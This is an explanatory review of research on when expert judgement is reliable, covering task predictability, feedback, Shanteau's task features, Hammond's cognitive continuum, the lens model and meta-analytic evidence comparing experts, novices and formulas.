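# How the nature of a task shapes expert judgement and the human oversight of automated decisions

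## What does it mean to judge well, and why do experts differ so much?

Expert judgement is the assessment of a situation, or the prediction of an outcome, by someone with long training or experience in the field. Doctors, fire officers, lenders and weather forecasters make such judgements daily, usually with incomplete information and often with no time to work the problem out on paper. Psychologists have studied how good these judgements are since the mid-twentieth century. They have found that experienced people notice things beginners miss entirely in some fields, but do barely better than beginners in others, where a simple formula outperforms both. This difference matters to anyone choosing between a professional and an algorithm, or assigning a person to oversee a machine.

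A fire officer once led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the seat of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than it should have. He backed off, tried again, and noticed that the house was becoming intensely hot and very quiet. He didn't understand what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), who collected the story, suggest in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water didn't fit together as they normally do.

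Nurses in neonatal intensive care have a similar reputation. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a 1993 study in which Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed nurses who could identify infants developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they did it, but when they were asked about particular cases, it emerged that they relied on a range of signs. Some of these signs were absent from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

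In contrast, clinicians, mostly psychologists, made less accurate forecasts about patients and students than simple statistical formulas did in almost every comparison that the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed in 1954. These clinicians also had training, experience and confidence in what they saw.

### Two research traditions

The first tradition, naturalistic decision making, studies how experienced people decide under working conditions, and it began with chess. In the 1940s Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud over a position. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) recounts that the masters quickly produced a few very good moves, while novices considered more moves and worse ones. William Chase and Herbert Simon showed in 1973 that masters could reproduce a board after a brief look, but only if the position could have arisen in a real game. When the pieces were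 placed at random, the masters lost their advantage. Chase and Simon estimated that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 familiar patterns. Gary Klein applied the idea to firefighting. He and his colleagues interviewed 26 commanders, who had 23 years' experience on average, about 32 incidents containing 156 points at which more than one course of action was open. They found signs of a commander comparing options at fewer than 12% of these points. At 127 of them, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and took the standard action for it, usually within a minute. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. The expert thinks of one plausible action, imagines carrying it out, and looks for another only if the first has a problem that is not easy to fix.

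The second tradition, heuristics and biases, is named after mental shortcuts (heuristics) and the systematic errors (biases) they sometimes cause. It descends from Meehl, whose book Daniel Kahneman read in 1955 while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Kahneman felt strongly after each assessment that he knew the candidate, but statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. He still had the feeling after seeing the statistics, and he called it the illusion of validity. In their first joint study, he and Amos Tversky asked experienced methodologists and statisticians, including two textbook authors, how large a sample they would choose in various research situations. Answering by intuition, they broke rules they certainly knew. Tversky and Kahneman took this as support for their suspicion that faulty statistical intuitions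 persist despite training and practice.

Klein and Kahneman expected to disagree about most things when they wrote a paper together, but they largely agreed. This was partly because researchers in their two traditions had been measuring different things.

### Two yardsticks

Researchers in the naturalistic tradition usually identify experts by asking their colleagues, so the best practitioners set the standard. If the other officers agree that a fire would have spread less under one captain than under another, the first captain counts as an expert. Researchers in the other tradition prefer a much harder standard, comparing the professional with a formula that makes the best possible use of the same information and is tested on new cases. Kahneman and Klein point out that an experienced clinician may well predict better than a novice but worse than a formula. One researcher could therefore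 report skill and another failure from the same judgements.

Neither reputation nor comparison with a formula is a safe measure of expertise on its own. People can be regarded as experts without performing well. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently, even eloquently, about the stars without ever predicting anything. They therefore follow the psychologist Anders Ericsson in requiring experts to show superior performance that they can reproduce. Losing to a formula, on the other hand, can make experts look worse than they are, because the margin may be very small. Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, notes that the formula and the expert scored nearly the same in many of the comparisons, which suggests that the task left little room for anyone to do well. A formula also needs recorded outcomes and information in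 a form it can use, which are hard to get in a house fire.

Klein and colleagues state that their well-known study of fire commanders examined how commanders decide, not whether they decide correctly, and they found errors of judgement in some incidents. They also relied on the officers' memories and had no group of beginners for comparison. Their most telling result may come from a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local officers had seen. Officers there matched the situation to a familiar type at only 10 of 22 decision points, compared with 117 of 134 across all the other incidents. Although they were the same sort of people with similar careers, they relied much less on recognition when the situation was unfamiliar.

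The evidence on nurses has a similar gap. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, interviewed neonatal nurses about necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease whose early signs (a swelling belly, a change of colour, less activity) all appear in reasonably healthy infants at some point in their stay. The nurses had learned to watch for combinations of signs and to read each sign against the baby's history. Militello compared 14 nurses whom managers had nominated as experts, who averaged ten years in neonatal intensive care, with five who averaged two years. She found few differences in how the two groups assessed infants. Perhaps two years is enough to learn the job, or perhaps five nurses are too few to show a difference. She asked each nurse to describe a correct suspicion, a false alarm and a miss, so the interviews include mistakes but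 don't measure how often a nurse is right.

*The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) covered four adult wards where nurses rated their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift and whenever it changed. The nurses flagged 492 possible deteriorations, and independent reviewers, who did not know the ratings, confirmed 380 of them, or 77%. The figure was 68% for nurses in their first year and 79% for the rest. Experience helped, but the gap is modest compared with the difference between the fireground stories and Meehl's clinicians.

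In *How good is our diagnostic intuition?*, Hoops, Fackler and colleagues (2020) asked nurses and doctors in a children's intensive care unit to predict whether a blood culture would show an infection. The staff correctly predicted 82% of the positive results, but only 28% of their positive predictions were right, compared with 96% of their negative ones. The overall share of correct predictions is not enough to show how well they judged. Of their 398 predictions, 71% were right, whereas someone who predicted "negative" every time would have scored 87% but missed every infected child.

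### The terms of the comparison

A *cue* is a piece of information available at the time of judgement, such as an infant's colour, a test score or the sound of a fire. The *outcome* is the known result that the judge was trying to assess or predict, such as whether a culture grew bacteria.

*Predictability* is the accuracy that the best possible use of the available cues would achieve. It is a property of the task, and no judge can exceed it except by luck. Kahneman and Klein, who call it the "validity" of an environment, give share prices as an example of low predictability, because any public information that foretold a price would already have moved it. A task can be highly predictable even when its outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player, for example, loses many hands but still finds the better bets. Predictability also depends on which cues are available, so a new blood test can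 make an illness more predictable without changing the illness.

*Outcome feedback* means learning, after making a judgement, what happened. A ward nurse often gets it within hours, but a life insurance underwriter may wait decades because, as Bolger observes, most claims arrive many years after the decision to insure.

Two further terms apply to judgements expressed as probabilities. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. People are often poorly calibrated. Larrick and Feiler report that predictions made with 90% confidence typically come true only about 70% of the time. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event occurs than to cases where it does not.

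Medical researchers often measure discrimination by pairing patients who had the event with patients who did not, and counting how often the one who had it scored higher. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. For the nurses' worry as a predictor of transfer to intensive care within a day, Romero-Brufau and colleagues report 0.92 or more, depending on how finely they divided the scale. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* gives a range of 0.62 to 0.78 for the automated warning scores in common use. The comparison probably makes the nurses look better than they are, because they nearly always called a doctor or other clinician when their worry rose, so the worry may have helped bring about some of the transfers it predicted.

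The *Brier score* takes in calibration and discrimination at once. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. The table gives the squared error per day for four forecasters and their resulting scores.

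| Forecast | Each of 30 rainy days | Each of 70 dry days | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 90% on rainy days, 10% on dry days | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who always says 30% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose another forecaster says 90% before every rainy day and 10% before every dry one. This forecaster is miscalibrated, because the probabilities should have been 100% and 0%, but discriminates perfectly between rainy and dry days and scores far better.

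The Brier score can be split into three parts by grouping the days by stated probability. It equals the calibration error (the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency in each group), minus the discrimination (the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency), plus a term that depends only on how common rain is, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The constant forecaster scores 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, and the bold one scores 0.01 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.01. The bold forecaster's fault is easier to repair, because anyone with the record can remove the error by replacing "90%" with "100%" and "10%" with "0%". Relabelling can't fix the constant forecaster's fault, which is having no information about which days will be wet.

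The last term also makes it risky to compare scores between fields. Where it rains on 5 days in 100, a forecaster who knows only that average, and so forecasts a 5% chance of rain every day, scores just under 0.05. The same score in the wetter place would suggest great skill.

### The claim to be tested

Both yardsticks can be expressed on this scale. Suppose novices score 0.21 on a task, an experienced professional 0.16 and a formula 0.13, while the best possible use of the cues would give 0.12. A naturalistic researcher will notice that the professional beats the novices by 0.05, and a sceptic will notice that the formula beats the professional by 0.03. On another task, the novices might again score 0.21 but the best possible score might be 0.20. The same professional could then beat the novices by at most 0.01, and more talent or another twenty years in the job would not raise that limit.

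Kahneman and Klein hold that skilled intuition develops when the environment is predictable enough and the judge has had adequate opportunity to learn it. They also argue that a judge's feeling of confidence is a poor guide to whether both conditions are met. Larrick and Feiler see a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions one can specify.

Some cases seem to count against the claim that features of the task, more than talent or years of practice, decide how well experts judge. Baseball scouts had ample chance to learn, yet according to an account cited by Kahneman and Klein, they let a player's looks sway them too much. Bolger describes a study in which soil judges relied on irrelevant material in the sample, even though soil judges can check themselves against laboratory analysis. Talent also matters, since most devoted chess players never become grandmasters.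 The claim can still hold if such cases are exceptions, and if the quality of experts' judgement varies more between kinds of task than within the same task.

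## Which features of a task are said to make experts reliable?

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) proposed that sceptics and admirers of experts were both right, but about different fields. The sceptics had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. The admirers, who worked in cognitive science, had mostly studied experts in fields such as physics, where the object of study stays the same while the expert thinks about it.

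In Shanteau's theory, an expert's competence depends on five components. Four belong to the person: sufficient knowledge of the field, the psychological traits associated with experts, the cognitive skills needed for tough decisions, and the ability to use appropriate decision strategies. The fifth is a task with suitable characteristics. Someone with the first four could therefore still judge badly if the task is unsuitable. Shanteau thought that researchers had paid too little attention to the task, and he drew up a table of the task features associated with good and poor performance.

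| Experts tend to judge well when | Experts tend to judge badly when |
|---|---|
| the things they judge are static | the things they judge change |
| they decide about things | they decide about behaviour |
| experts agree on what they are looking at | experts disagree on what they are looking at |
| problems are more predictable | problems are less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
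| the task repeats | each task is unique |
| feedback is available | feedback is unavailable |
| objective analysis is available | only subjective analysis is available |
| the problem breaks down into parts | the problem does not break down |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

A grain inspector's task has nearly all the features in the left-hand column. The sample doesn't change, thousands like it have been graded before, and a laboratory can check the grade. A judge's decision on bail has far fewer of these features. The defendant's behaviour depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, and if the judge refuses bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have absconded. Tolerance of errors, also in the left-hand column, may help because people who can admit mistakes find it easier to learn from them, though one might expect a profession that tolerates no mistakes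 to make fewer.

Shanteau also sorted professions into two lists, which Kahneman and Klein reproduce. He found evidence of expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

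### From ten features to two conditions

Kahneman and Klein set only two conditions for expert intuition to be reliable, and they derive both from a theory of what intuition is. Herbert Simon, who had studied chess masters with William Chase, wrote that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings stored information to mind, and that information supplies the answer. On this account, a nurse recognises an infection much as a small child recognises a dog, and neither needs to be able to list the cues.

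The child can tell dogs from cats because they look different and because she has met enough of both. The nurse's intuition depends on the same two things. Certain signs must actually go with infection, and the nurse must have seen those signs, and found out what followed, often enough to remember the connection. Kahneman and Klein regard both conditions as necessary. The environment must have regular cues, and people must have an adequate opportunity to learn them, which means prolonged practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. Practice can do harm where the feedback misleads, in what the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a wicked environment. When both conditions hold, people of sufficient talent will eventually develop skill, though some faster than others.

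The shorter list drops the requirement that the things being judged are static. This seems right, because a burning house changes by the minute, and test pilots, who are on Shanteau's own list of successes, judge aircraft in flight.

In poker the outcome of a hand is uncertain but the odds are regular. Suppose a player of Texas hold'em has four hearts, counting the cards on the table, and one more card is to come. The player has seen six cards, and nine of the other 46 are hearts, so the chance of completing a flush is about 20%. If staying in costs £10, there is £60 to win and a flush would win the hand, staying in gains about £3.70 on average (0.196 × 60 − 0.804 × 10), although it loses about four times in five. Those odds don't change, so a player who learns to spot such bets can keep using the skill. Kahneman and Klein put warfare in the same class, but that is much harder to check because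 nobody can repeat the same battle thousands of times.

Kahneman and Klein argue that experts can't tell from their own confidence whether the two conditions hold, because skilled and unskilled intuitions feel the same. They give the example of Julie, a student about to graduate who read fluently at the age of four. Asked to guess her grade average, most people immediately think of one about as impressive as her early reading. They have answered an easier question, how precocious Julie was, without noticing. Early reading is only weakly related to later grades, so their guess should be much closer to the average student's. People also become more confident when the evidence is consistent, regardless of its quality. An analyst who reads five reports that agree because they all repeat one rumour may feel surer than one who reads two independent reports that differ in places.

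Some professionals seem to know their limits. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence, according to Kahneman and Klein, who associate this restraint with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. An expert's confidence is most reliable under these conditions, but it also adds the least information there, because a reader who knows that the expert works under them already has grounds for trust.

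Both conditions apply to individual tasks, and some tasks in a profession may meet them while others do not. An auditor may quickly learn whether customers paid the debts listed in a company's accounts but rarely learn which clients were committing fraud. One would then expect the auditor to have real skill at assessing those debts and little at detecting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the norm in professional life. Shanteau told them that auditors may do much worse with "soft" data, such as indications of fraud, than with "hard" data, such as accounts receivable. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain more successfully than hail. Financial analysts may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed commercially but unable to judge whether its shares are underpriced.

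Klein associates fractionated expertise with a fire commander or doctor who meets an unfamiliar case in a familiar job. In his view, part of being an expert is recognising that the case is unfamiliar. Kahneman is more worried about professionals who use their knowledge for a new purpose without noticing the change. A psychotherapist may get ample feedback on how a patient responds within a session but very little on how the patient is doing five years later. The confidence gained from the short-term judgements then carries over to the long-term ones.

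### Matching the way of thinking to the task

Kenneth Hammond, a psychologist at the University of Colorado, instead used the features of tasks to determine when an expert should rely on intuition and when on analysis. His cognitive continuum theory places the two at opposite ends of a scale, with what he calls quasi-rationality, or common sense, between them. Intuition is fast, mostly unconscious and somewhat inconsistent. It combines cues roughly as a weighted average would, and its errors are usually moderate. Analysis is slow, conscious and consistent. It applies a rule made for the task and makes few errors, though some are very large.

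Tasks have positions on a matching scale. People tend to use intuition when a task presents many overlapping cues at once, they have to assess the cues by eye, and nobody has a rule for combining them. They tend to use analysis when a task has a few cues that instruments can measure and an accepted formula for combining them. Hammond predicted that people would judge best when their way of thinking matched the task.

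Hammond lists an uncertain outcome as one of the features that lead people to use intuition, whereas Kahneman and Klein say that people cannot develop skilled intuition where outcomes are unpredictable. Both can be right, because Hammond compares a person's intuition with the same person's analysis, and on an unpredictable task intuition may be the better of the two even if both are poor.

Hammond, Hamm and colleagues (1984), in *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition*, tested the prediction on 21 highway engineers, each of whom gave about 20 hours. They later published the study as *Direct comparison of the efficacy of intuitive and analytical cognition* (1987). The engineers judged 40 stretches of rural road in Colorado for three qualities:

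- **Beauty** was the task for intuition, since engineers have no rule for it. The correct answer was a score derived from the ratings of 91 citizens.
- **Safety** came in between, because engineers broadly agree on what matters but have no formula. The correct answer was the accident rate over seven years.
- **Capacity** was the task for analysis. The correct answer was the number of vehicles per hour given by the standard engineering manual.

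The engineers did each task in three ways. They watched film strips of the roads, which encouraged intuition. They read bar graphs of eight to ten measurements per road, which encouraged a mixture of intuition and analysis. They also wrote a formula, using pencil, paper and a calculator. The researchers scored each of the nine combinations of task and display on eight features, such as the number of cues and how far they overlapped. They also scored each engineer's thinking on four signs of analysis, including how consistently he judged and whether he trusted his method more than his answers.

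The engineers' thinking largely followed the task. The correlation between the two scores was positive for 19 of the 21 engineers and averaged 0.51. Engineers also tended to be more accurate when their thinking matched the task, but Hammond and colleagues call this relationship weak, as the correlation between mismatch and accuracy averaged −0.37.

The beauty task weakened the claim most. The engineers should have judged beauty best by looking at the roads, but 18 of the 21 were most accurate when they wrote a formula. None of them had ever tried to calculate beauty, so most just added up the factors. The citizens' ratings also behaved almost exactly like a weighted sum. The formulas therefore combined the factors as people do when they look at a road, but did so consistently across roads, and their results correlated 0.91 on average with the citizens' score.

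Analysis did worse on the other two tasks than its reputation suggests. On capacity, 11 of 20 engineers were more accurate with the film or the graphs than with their own formulas, and on safety 11 of 21 were. Some of the formulas failed because of slips. One engineer wrote 0.8 instead of 0.08 as the weight for the less important safety cues, so those cues dominated the result, which correlated only 0.07 with the accident rates. Another put an extra minus sign in his capacity formula, and its answers correlated −0.57 with the correct ones, the worst result on that task. Correcting that slip and a minor one would have made the same formula the best, at 0.88.

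All the engineers used the film, then the graphs, then the formulas, so practice may have improved their results with the formulas. That makes the good results from film and graphs more impressive and the success of the formulas for judging beauty slightly less impressive. The study gives good evidence that a task shapes how experts think, but much weaker evidence that a match between task and thinking makes them accurate.

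### When experts beat novices

Hammond and colleagues did not compare the engineers with novices. Spence and Brucks (1997) compared experts with novices in *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments*, and asked how the gap between them depends on the problem's structure. A well-structured problem makes clear which information matters and what to do with it. A novice can do nearly as well as an expert on a highly structured problem, while an expert may be unable to apply their knowledge to a problem with almost no structure. Spence and Brucks therefore predicted that experts would have the largest advantage on moderately structured problems.

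On a complex, moderately ill-structured problem, the experts chose fewer but more telling pieces of information than the novices did, and evaluated non-numerical information more consistently. Their judgements were more accurate than the novices' and closer to one another. They were also more confident, and in this case their confidence was justified. When the experimenters added structure to the problem, the benefits of expertise shrank, which supports the half of the prediction that concerns well-structured problems.

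The result shows that anyone using Shanteau's table has to decide whether "reliable" means accurate or better than an untrained person. Decision aids and problems that break down into parts should help experts judge well, but they help novices too, perhaps more, so they can raise an expert's accuracy while reducing the reason for hiring one.

### Do the features explain the success?

Shanteau compiled his lists from studies that others had done for other purposes, then looked for features that separated the good performers from the bad. With 21 professions and ten features, some pattern was likely to turn up. The standard of comparison also differed along with the type of field. By his own account, the studies of fields such as physics came from a tradition of comparing experts with novices, while those of fields such as clinical psychology came from decision researchers, who often compared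 experts with formulas. The lists might look different if someone had compared the physicists with the best possible formula, or the psychologists with first-year students.

Nurses, physicians and auditors may appear on both lists because their expertise is fractionated, or because both groups of researchers happened to study them. Kahneman and Klein report that auditors are better with hard data than with soft data, which favours the first explanation, but their only source for this is a personal communication from Shanteau.

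Changing the measure of expertise again doesn't solve the problem. Some researchers expect real experts to agree, an assumption that Shanteau (2000) rejects in *Why Do Experts Disagree?* because disagreement has ordinary structural and functional causes. Others look at how experts work. Robinson, Shalin and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters in Expert Performance*, observed emergency physicians and found that fully licensed doctors adjusted how they set goals for patients and how they reduced uncertainty to suit the circumstances, while trainees did not. This difference doesn't show whose patients did better.

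The features tend to occur together. Chess has a static board, frequent repetition and clear feedback, while a psychiatrist predicting violence has none of these, so comparing chess masters with psychiatrists can't show which feature matters. Some features may also result from expertise. Meteorologists have good computer models partly because earlier meteorologists learned how weather works, so having decision aids may be a sign that a field has already succeeded.

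Research on auditors had the same difficulty. Bonner (1994) notes in *A Model of the Effects of Audit Task Complexity* that researchers had often explained mixed results about experience after the fact, by saying that some tasks must have been more complex than others. But the tasks and the auditors also differed in other ways, so it was unclear how much complexity explained.

Two replies seem strong. The first is that mixed cases can separate features that usually go together. Test pilots, for example, suggest that experts can perform well without static conditions. The second is that experiments can change one aspect of a task while keeping the measure of performance fixed, as Spence and Brucks did with structure. Neither reply is enough to defend all ten rows of the table, but they do support the narrower idea that the task affects how well experts perform.

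The most serious objection is that a task's predictability is easily inferred from the expert success it is supposed to explain. Kahneman and Klein come close to doing this. They discuss Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, in which experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers, and say that such consistent failure suggests the problem lies in the environment. That may be true, but unpredictability does not explain the experts' failure if that failure is the evidence for it. Kahneman and Klein also call medicine and firefighting fairly regular environments without measuring how regular they are.

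Their argument that share prices already reflect public information is better, because it doesn't depend on how well stockbrokers perform and so can help to explain why they perform badly. On political forecasting, they argue that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and that nobody could have known this in advance. This makes it plausible that some events can't be forecast, but it doesn't show how many, or how far ahead forecasting becomes difficult.

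Where records exist, researchers can measure predictability directly by fitting a formula to the cues and outcomes, without using the experts' judgements. Hammond and colleagues did this and found that the best weighting of ten cues correlated 0.81 with the accident rates, after a correction for the small number of roads. The figure for beauty was 0.92, and capacity could be calculated exactly from the measurements with the manual's procedure. The engineer with the stray minus sign did very badly on the capacity task, the most predictable of the three, which shows that a task's predictability is not the same as experts' success at it.

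If a formula predicts new cases well, the task is predictable, but a formula may predict badly only because the researchers chose the wrong cues. For example, a formula fitted to the published signs of infection in infants would have missed the signs that the neonatal nurses were using and that the literature left out. Showing that a task is unpredictable therefore requires an argument like the one about share prices, or the failure of many different methods using many different cues.

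The opportunity to learn is easier to measure independently of whether the expert's judgements are right. An observer can count how many of the judgements are followed by a known outcome, and how long the expert waits for it. Robinson and colleagues point out that emergency physicians rarely get definitive feedback on the final diagnosis, because they send patients home or admit them to a ward.

Bonner suggests how to specify the other features in advance. She defines a task's complexity by the amount and clarity of its input, processing and output, and treats low predictability as making the processing less clear. She then reanalysed earlier studies of two auditing tasks, interpreting the ratios in a company's accounts and judging whether a company can stay in business. Performance fell as complexity rose relative to the auditor's skill. In the ratio task, however, skill drove the relationship,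 which counts against the idea that the task matters more than the person.

Bonner also describes an experiment by Simnett and Trotman that varied predictability. Some auditors judged how likely companies were to go bankrupt within one year, and others judged how likely they were to do so within two years, which the cues predicted less well. If the two groups were equally able, any difference in their accuracy must come from the task.

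## How much of an expert's accuracy comes from the task, and how much from the expert?

Simnett and Trotman needed two similar groups of auditors to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the people doing it. The *lens model* can make a similar separation for a single judge. It comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who in 1952 described people as viewing whatever they judge through a set of cues, as if through a lens. In 1964 Kenneth Hammond and other psychologists turned this idea into a statistical method.

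### The lens model step by step

Suppose an admissions tutor predicts the first-year marks of 100 students from each student's test score, school grades and strength of reference. A year later the students have their actual marks.

An analyst first finds the linear formula that best reproduces the tutor's predictions. A linear formula multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results, and regression is the standard technique for finding the best weights. The analyst then uses regression on the same three cues to find the formula that best reproduces the actual marks. The two formulas usually have different weights. For example, the tutor may rely heavily on the reference when the test score is a better guide. Finally, the analyst calculates five correlations.

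| Symbol | Name | The correlation between |
|---|---|---|
| r | achievement | the judgements and the outcomes |
| G | matching | the results of the two formulas |
| Re | predictability | the outcome formula's results and the outcomes |
| Rs | consistency | the judge formula's results and the judgements |
| C | unmodelled knowledge | what the two formulas fail to reproduce |

These five numbers always satisfy the lens model equation:

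r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

The equation follows from the arithmetic of regression, not from a theory of how people think. Each prediction consists of a part that the tutor's formula reproduces and a remainder, and each mark divides in the same way. The remainders have no linear relation to the cues, so the predictions can agree with the marks only through the reproducible parts, which gives the first term, or through the remainders, which gives the second. The multipliers in these terms are standard deviations. If predictions and marks are both on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, the reproducible parts have standard deviations of Rs and Re, and the remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − Rs²) and √(1 − Re²).

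A judge can weight cues quite wrongly and still score well on matching. Suppose two unrelated cues are on the same scale, and one deserves twice the weight of the other. A judge who weights them equally still has a G of 0.95, and one who reverses the weights has a G of 0.80. A judge does very badly on matching only by ignoring the important cues or reading them backwards. The highway engineer who misplaced a decimal point nearly did that, although he applied his formula consistently.

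C is positive if the tutor knows something useful that the formulas leave out. The tutor may have noticed a thoughtful essay that nobody recorded as a cue, or may realise that a poor reference matters only when the grades are poor too.

### The ceiling

Suppose an experienced judge has G = 0.90 and Rs = 0.85, and C is zero, so the second term disappears. On a task where Re is 0.95, the judge achieves 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.73. On one where Re is 0.40, the same judge achieves 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.31. G and Rs are the same on both tasks, though anyone who saw only the results would think the judge was much worse at the second. The table also includes a beginner with G = 0.60 and Rs = 0.75.

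| | Achievement where Re = 0.95 | Achievement where Re = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced judge | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Beginner | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Perfect matching and consistency | 0.95 | 0.40 |

The experienced judge's lead over the beginner falls from 0.30 to 0.13, although neither judge's skill has changed. An unpredictable task makes everyone less accurate and makes good judges harder to tell from bad ones.

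A judge can exceed this limit by using knowledge that the linear model leaves out. If the experienced judge had a C of 0.30 on the unpredictable task, the second term would add about 0.14 and achievement would rise to 0.45, above the best linear formula's 0.40. Re is therefore only an estimate of predictability, and it limits only people who use the recorded cues linearly.

The ceiling effect is different from Kahneman and Klein's claim that people can't develop skilled intuition in an irregular environment, though the two are easy to confuse. The ceiling follows from arithmetic, and it would lower the accuracy of even a judge who had nothing left to learn. Kahneman and Klein's claim is about learning, and it could be false. If it is true, people who work on unpredictable tasks should have lower G or Rs as well as a lower ceiling, and researchers can use the lens model to check whether they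 do.

### Do people judge worse where outcomes are less predictable?

Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007), collects lens model results from 78 papers dating from 1954 to 2006. It covers almost 320,000 individual judgements across 259 environments, meaning tasks or versions of tasks that a group of people judged. The 2008 journal version covers 249 environments from 86 papers.

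In the 2007 working paper, the correlation between people's judgements and the actual outcomes (achievement) averaged 0.55. People weighted the cues well on the whole: matching (G), which measures how closely their weighting fitted the one that best predicts the outcome, averaged 0.81 and was above 0.91 in half the environments. Consistency, which measures how well a linear model of the cues fits the judgements, averaged 0.80. Predictability, which measures how well such a model fits the outcomes, averaged 0.79. C, the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained, averaged 0.05.

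Karelaia and Hogarth found practically no correlation between predictability and either matching or consistency. People judged about as skilfully in the unpredictable environments as in the predictable ones, and the 2008 article reports the same conclusion. This counts against the claim about learning, but 208 of the 259 environments were laboratory tasks, often with two or three cues, and many of the participants were learning the task from scratch over about a hundred trials. They learned more from being told how the cues worked than from seeing outcomes. A hundred trials may be too few for an environment's predictability to have much effect on skill.

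The results differ in field studies. Across the 45 field environments with the necessary figures, the 2007 paper reports a correlation of 0.52 between predictability and consistency. Matching correlated only 0.22 with predictability, which is not statistically significant, though 45 environments are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The product of G and Rs, Karelaia and Hogarth's measure of the human part of achievement, correlated 0.35 with predictability. People at work seem to judge more skilfully where outcomes are more predictable, mainly because they are more consistent there.

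That result needs some caution, because a regression with many cues and few cases fits well by chance. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) lists a study in which prison psychologists and case managers predicted violence by 33 inmates from 17 cues. A regression using all 17 cues would typically produce a multiple correlation of about 0.7 even if the cues were random numbers. This inflates both Re and Rs, so some of the correlation between them may come from differences in how many cues and cases the studies had. Predictable fields may also have more standard procedures, which would make people consistent whether or not they had learned anything from experience.

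### What else about the task matters?

Across all 259 environments in the 2007 paper, achievement correlated 0.77 with matching, 0.52 with consistency and 0.40 with task predictability. Karelaia and Hogarth conclude that predictability undoubtedly limits achievement but explains little of the difference in achievement between groups. At first sight, this suggests that differences in accuracy come more from the expert than from the task.

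However, the size of such correlations depends on which tasks researchers happened to study. Most of these tasks were fairly predictable. If several studies had asked people to predict lottery numbers, predictability would have accounted for much more of the variation in achievement, without any change in how people judge.

Matching also depends partly on the task. In the 2007 paper, G averaged 0.88 in environments with two or three cues and 0.71 in those with more, while consistency was about the same. Achievement was 0.63 with two cues, 0.55 with three and 0.51 with more than three. Extra cues can make an outcome more predictable, but they also give people more weights to get right.

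Achievement also depended on how much weight each cue deserved. It averaged 0.66 when all the cues deserved equal weight, but 0.51 when each cue deserved more weight than all the less important ones combined. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people start with simple expectations about how a task works. Treating the cues as equally important is a good default, and people need experience to learn that one matters far more than the rest.

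Judges sometimes did better when they had to find or assess the cues themselves. In environments with more than three cues, their achievement was 0.62, against 0.46 when the experimenter supplied the values. These judges were less consistent (0.75 against 0.83) but matched the environment better (0.80 against 0.67). They may have chosen cues they understood, or picked up information that the researchers didn't record. Much of the research on judgement uses printed profiles of numbers, so it may leave out something that experts are good at.

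### Are experts more accurate than novices?

Experts were no more accurate than novices in the 2007 paper. Average accuracy was 0.49 for experts, 0.59 for people with some training and 0.56 for novices, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Matching was lower for experts (0.68) than for novices (0.83).

These groups were mostly doing different tasks. A novice might be a student learning to combine two numbers in a laboratory, while an expert might be a doctor judging real patients. The experts' environments were less predictable (0.74 against 0.81 for novices), and C was higher for experts (0.17 against 0.03). At the experts' average levels of consistency and predictability, a C of 0.17 adds about 0.06 to achievement, a useful but small gain for knowledge built up over a career. When Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for C and predictability, they found that experts were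 more consistent than novices, but no better at matching and no more accurate overall.

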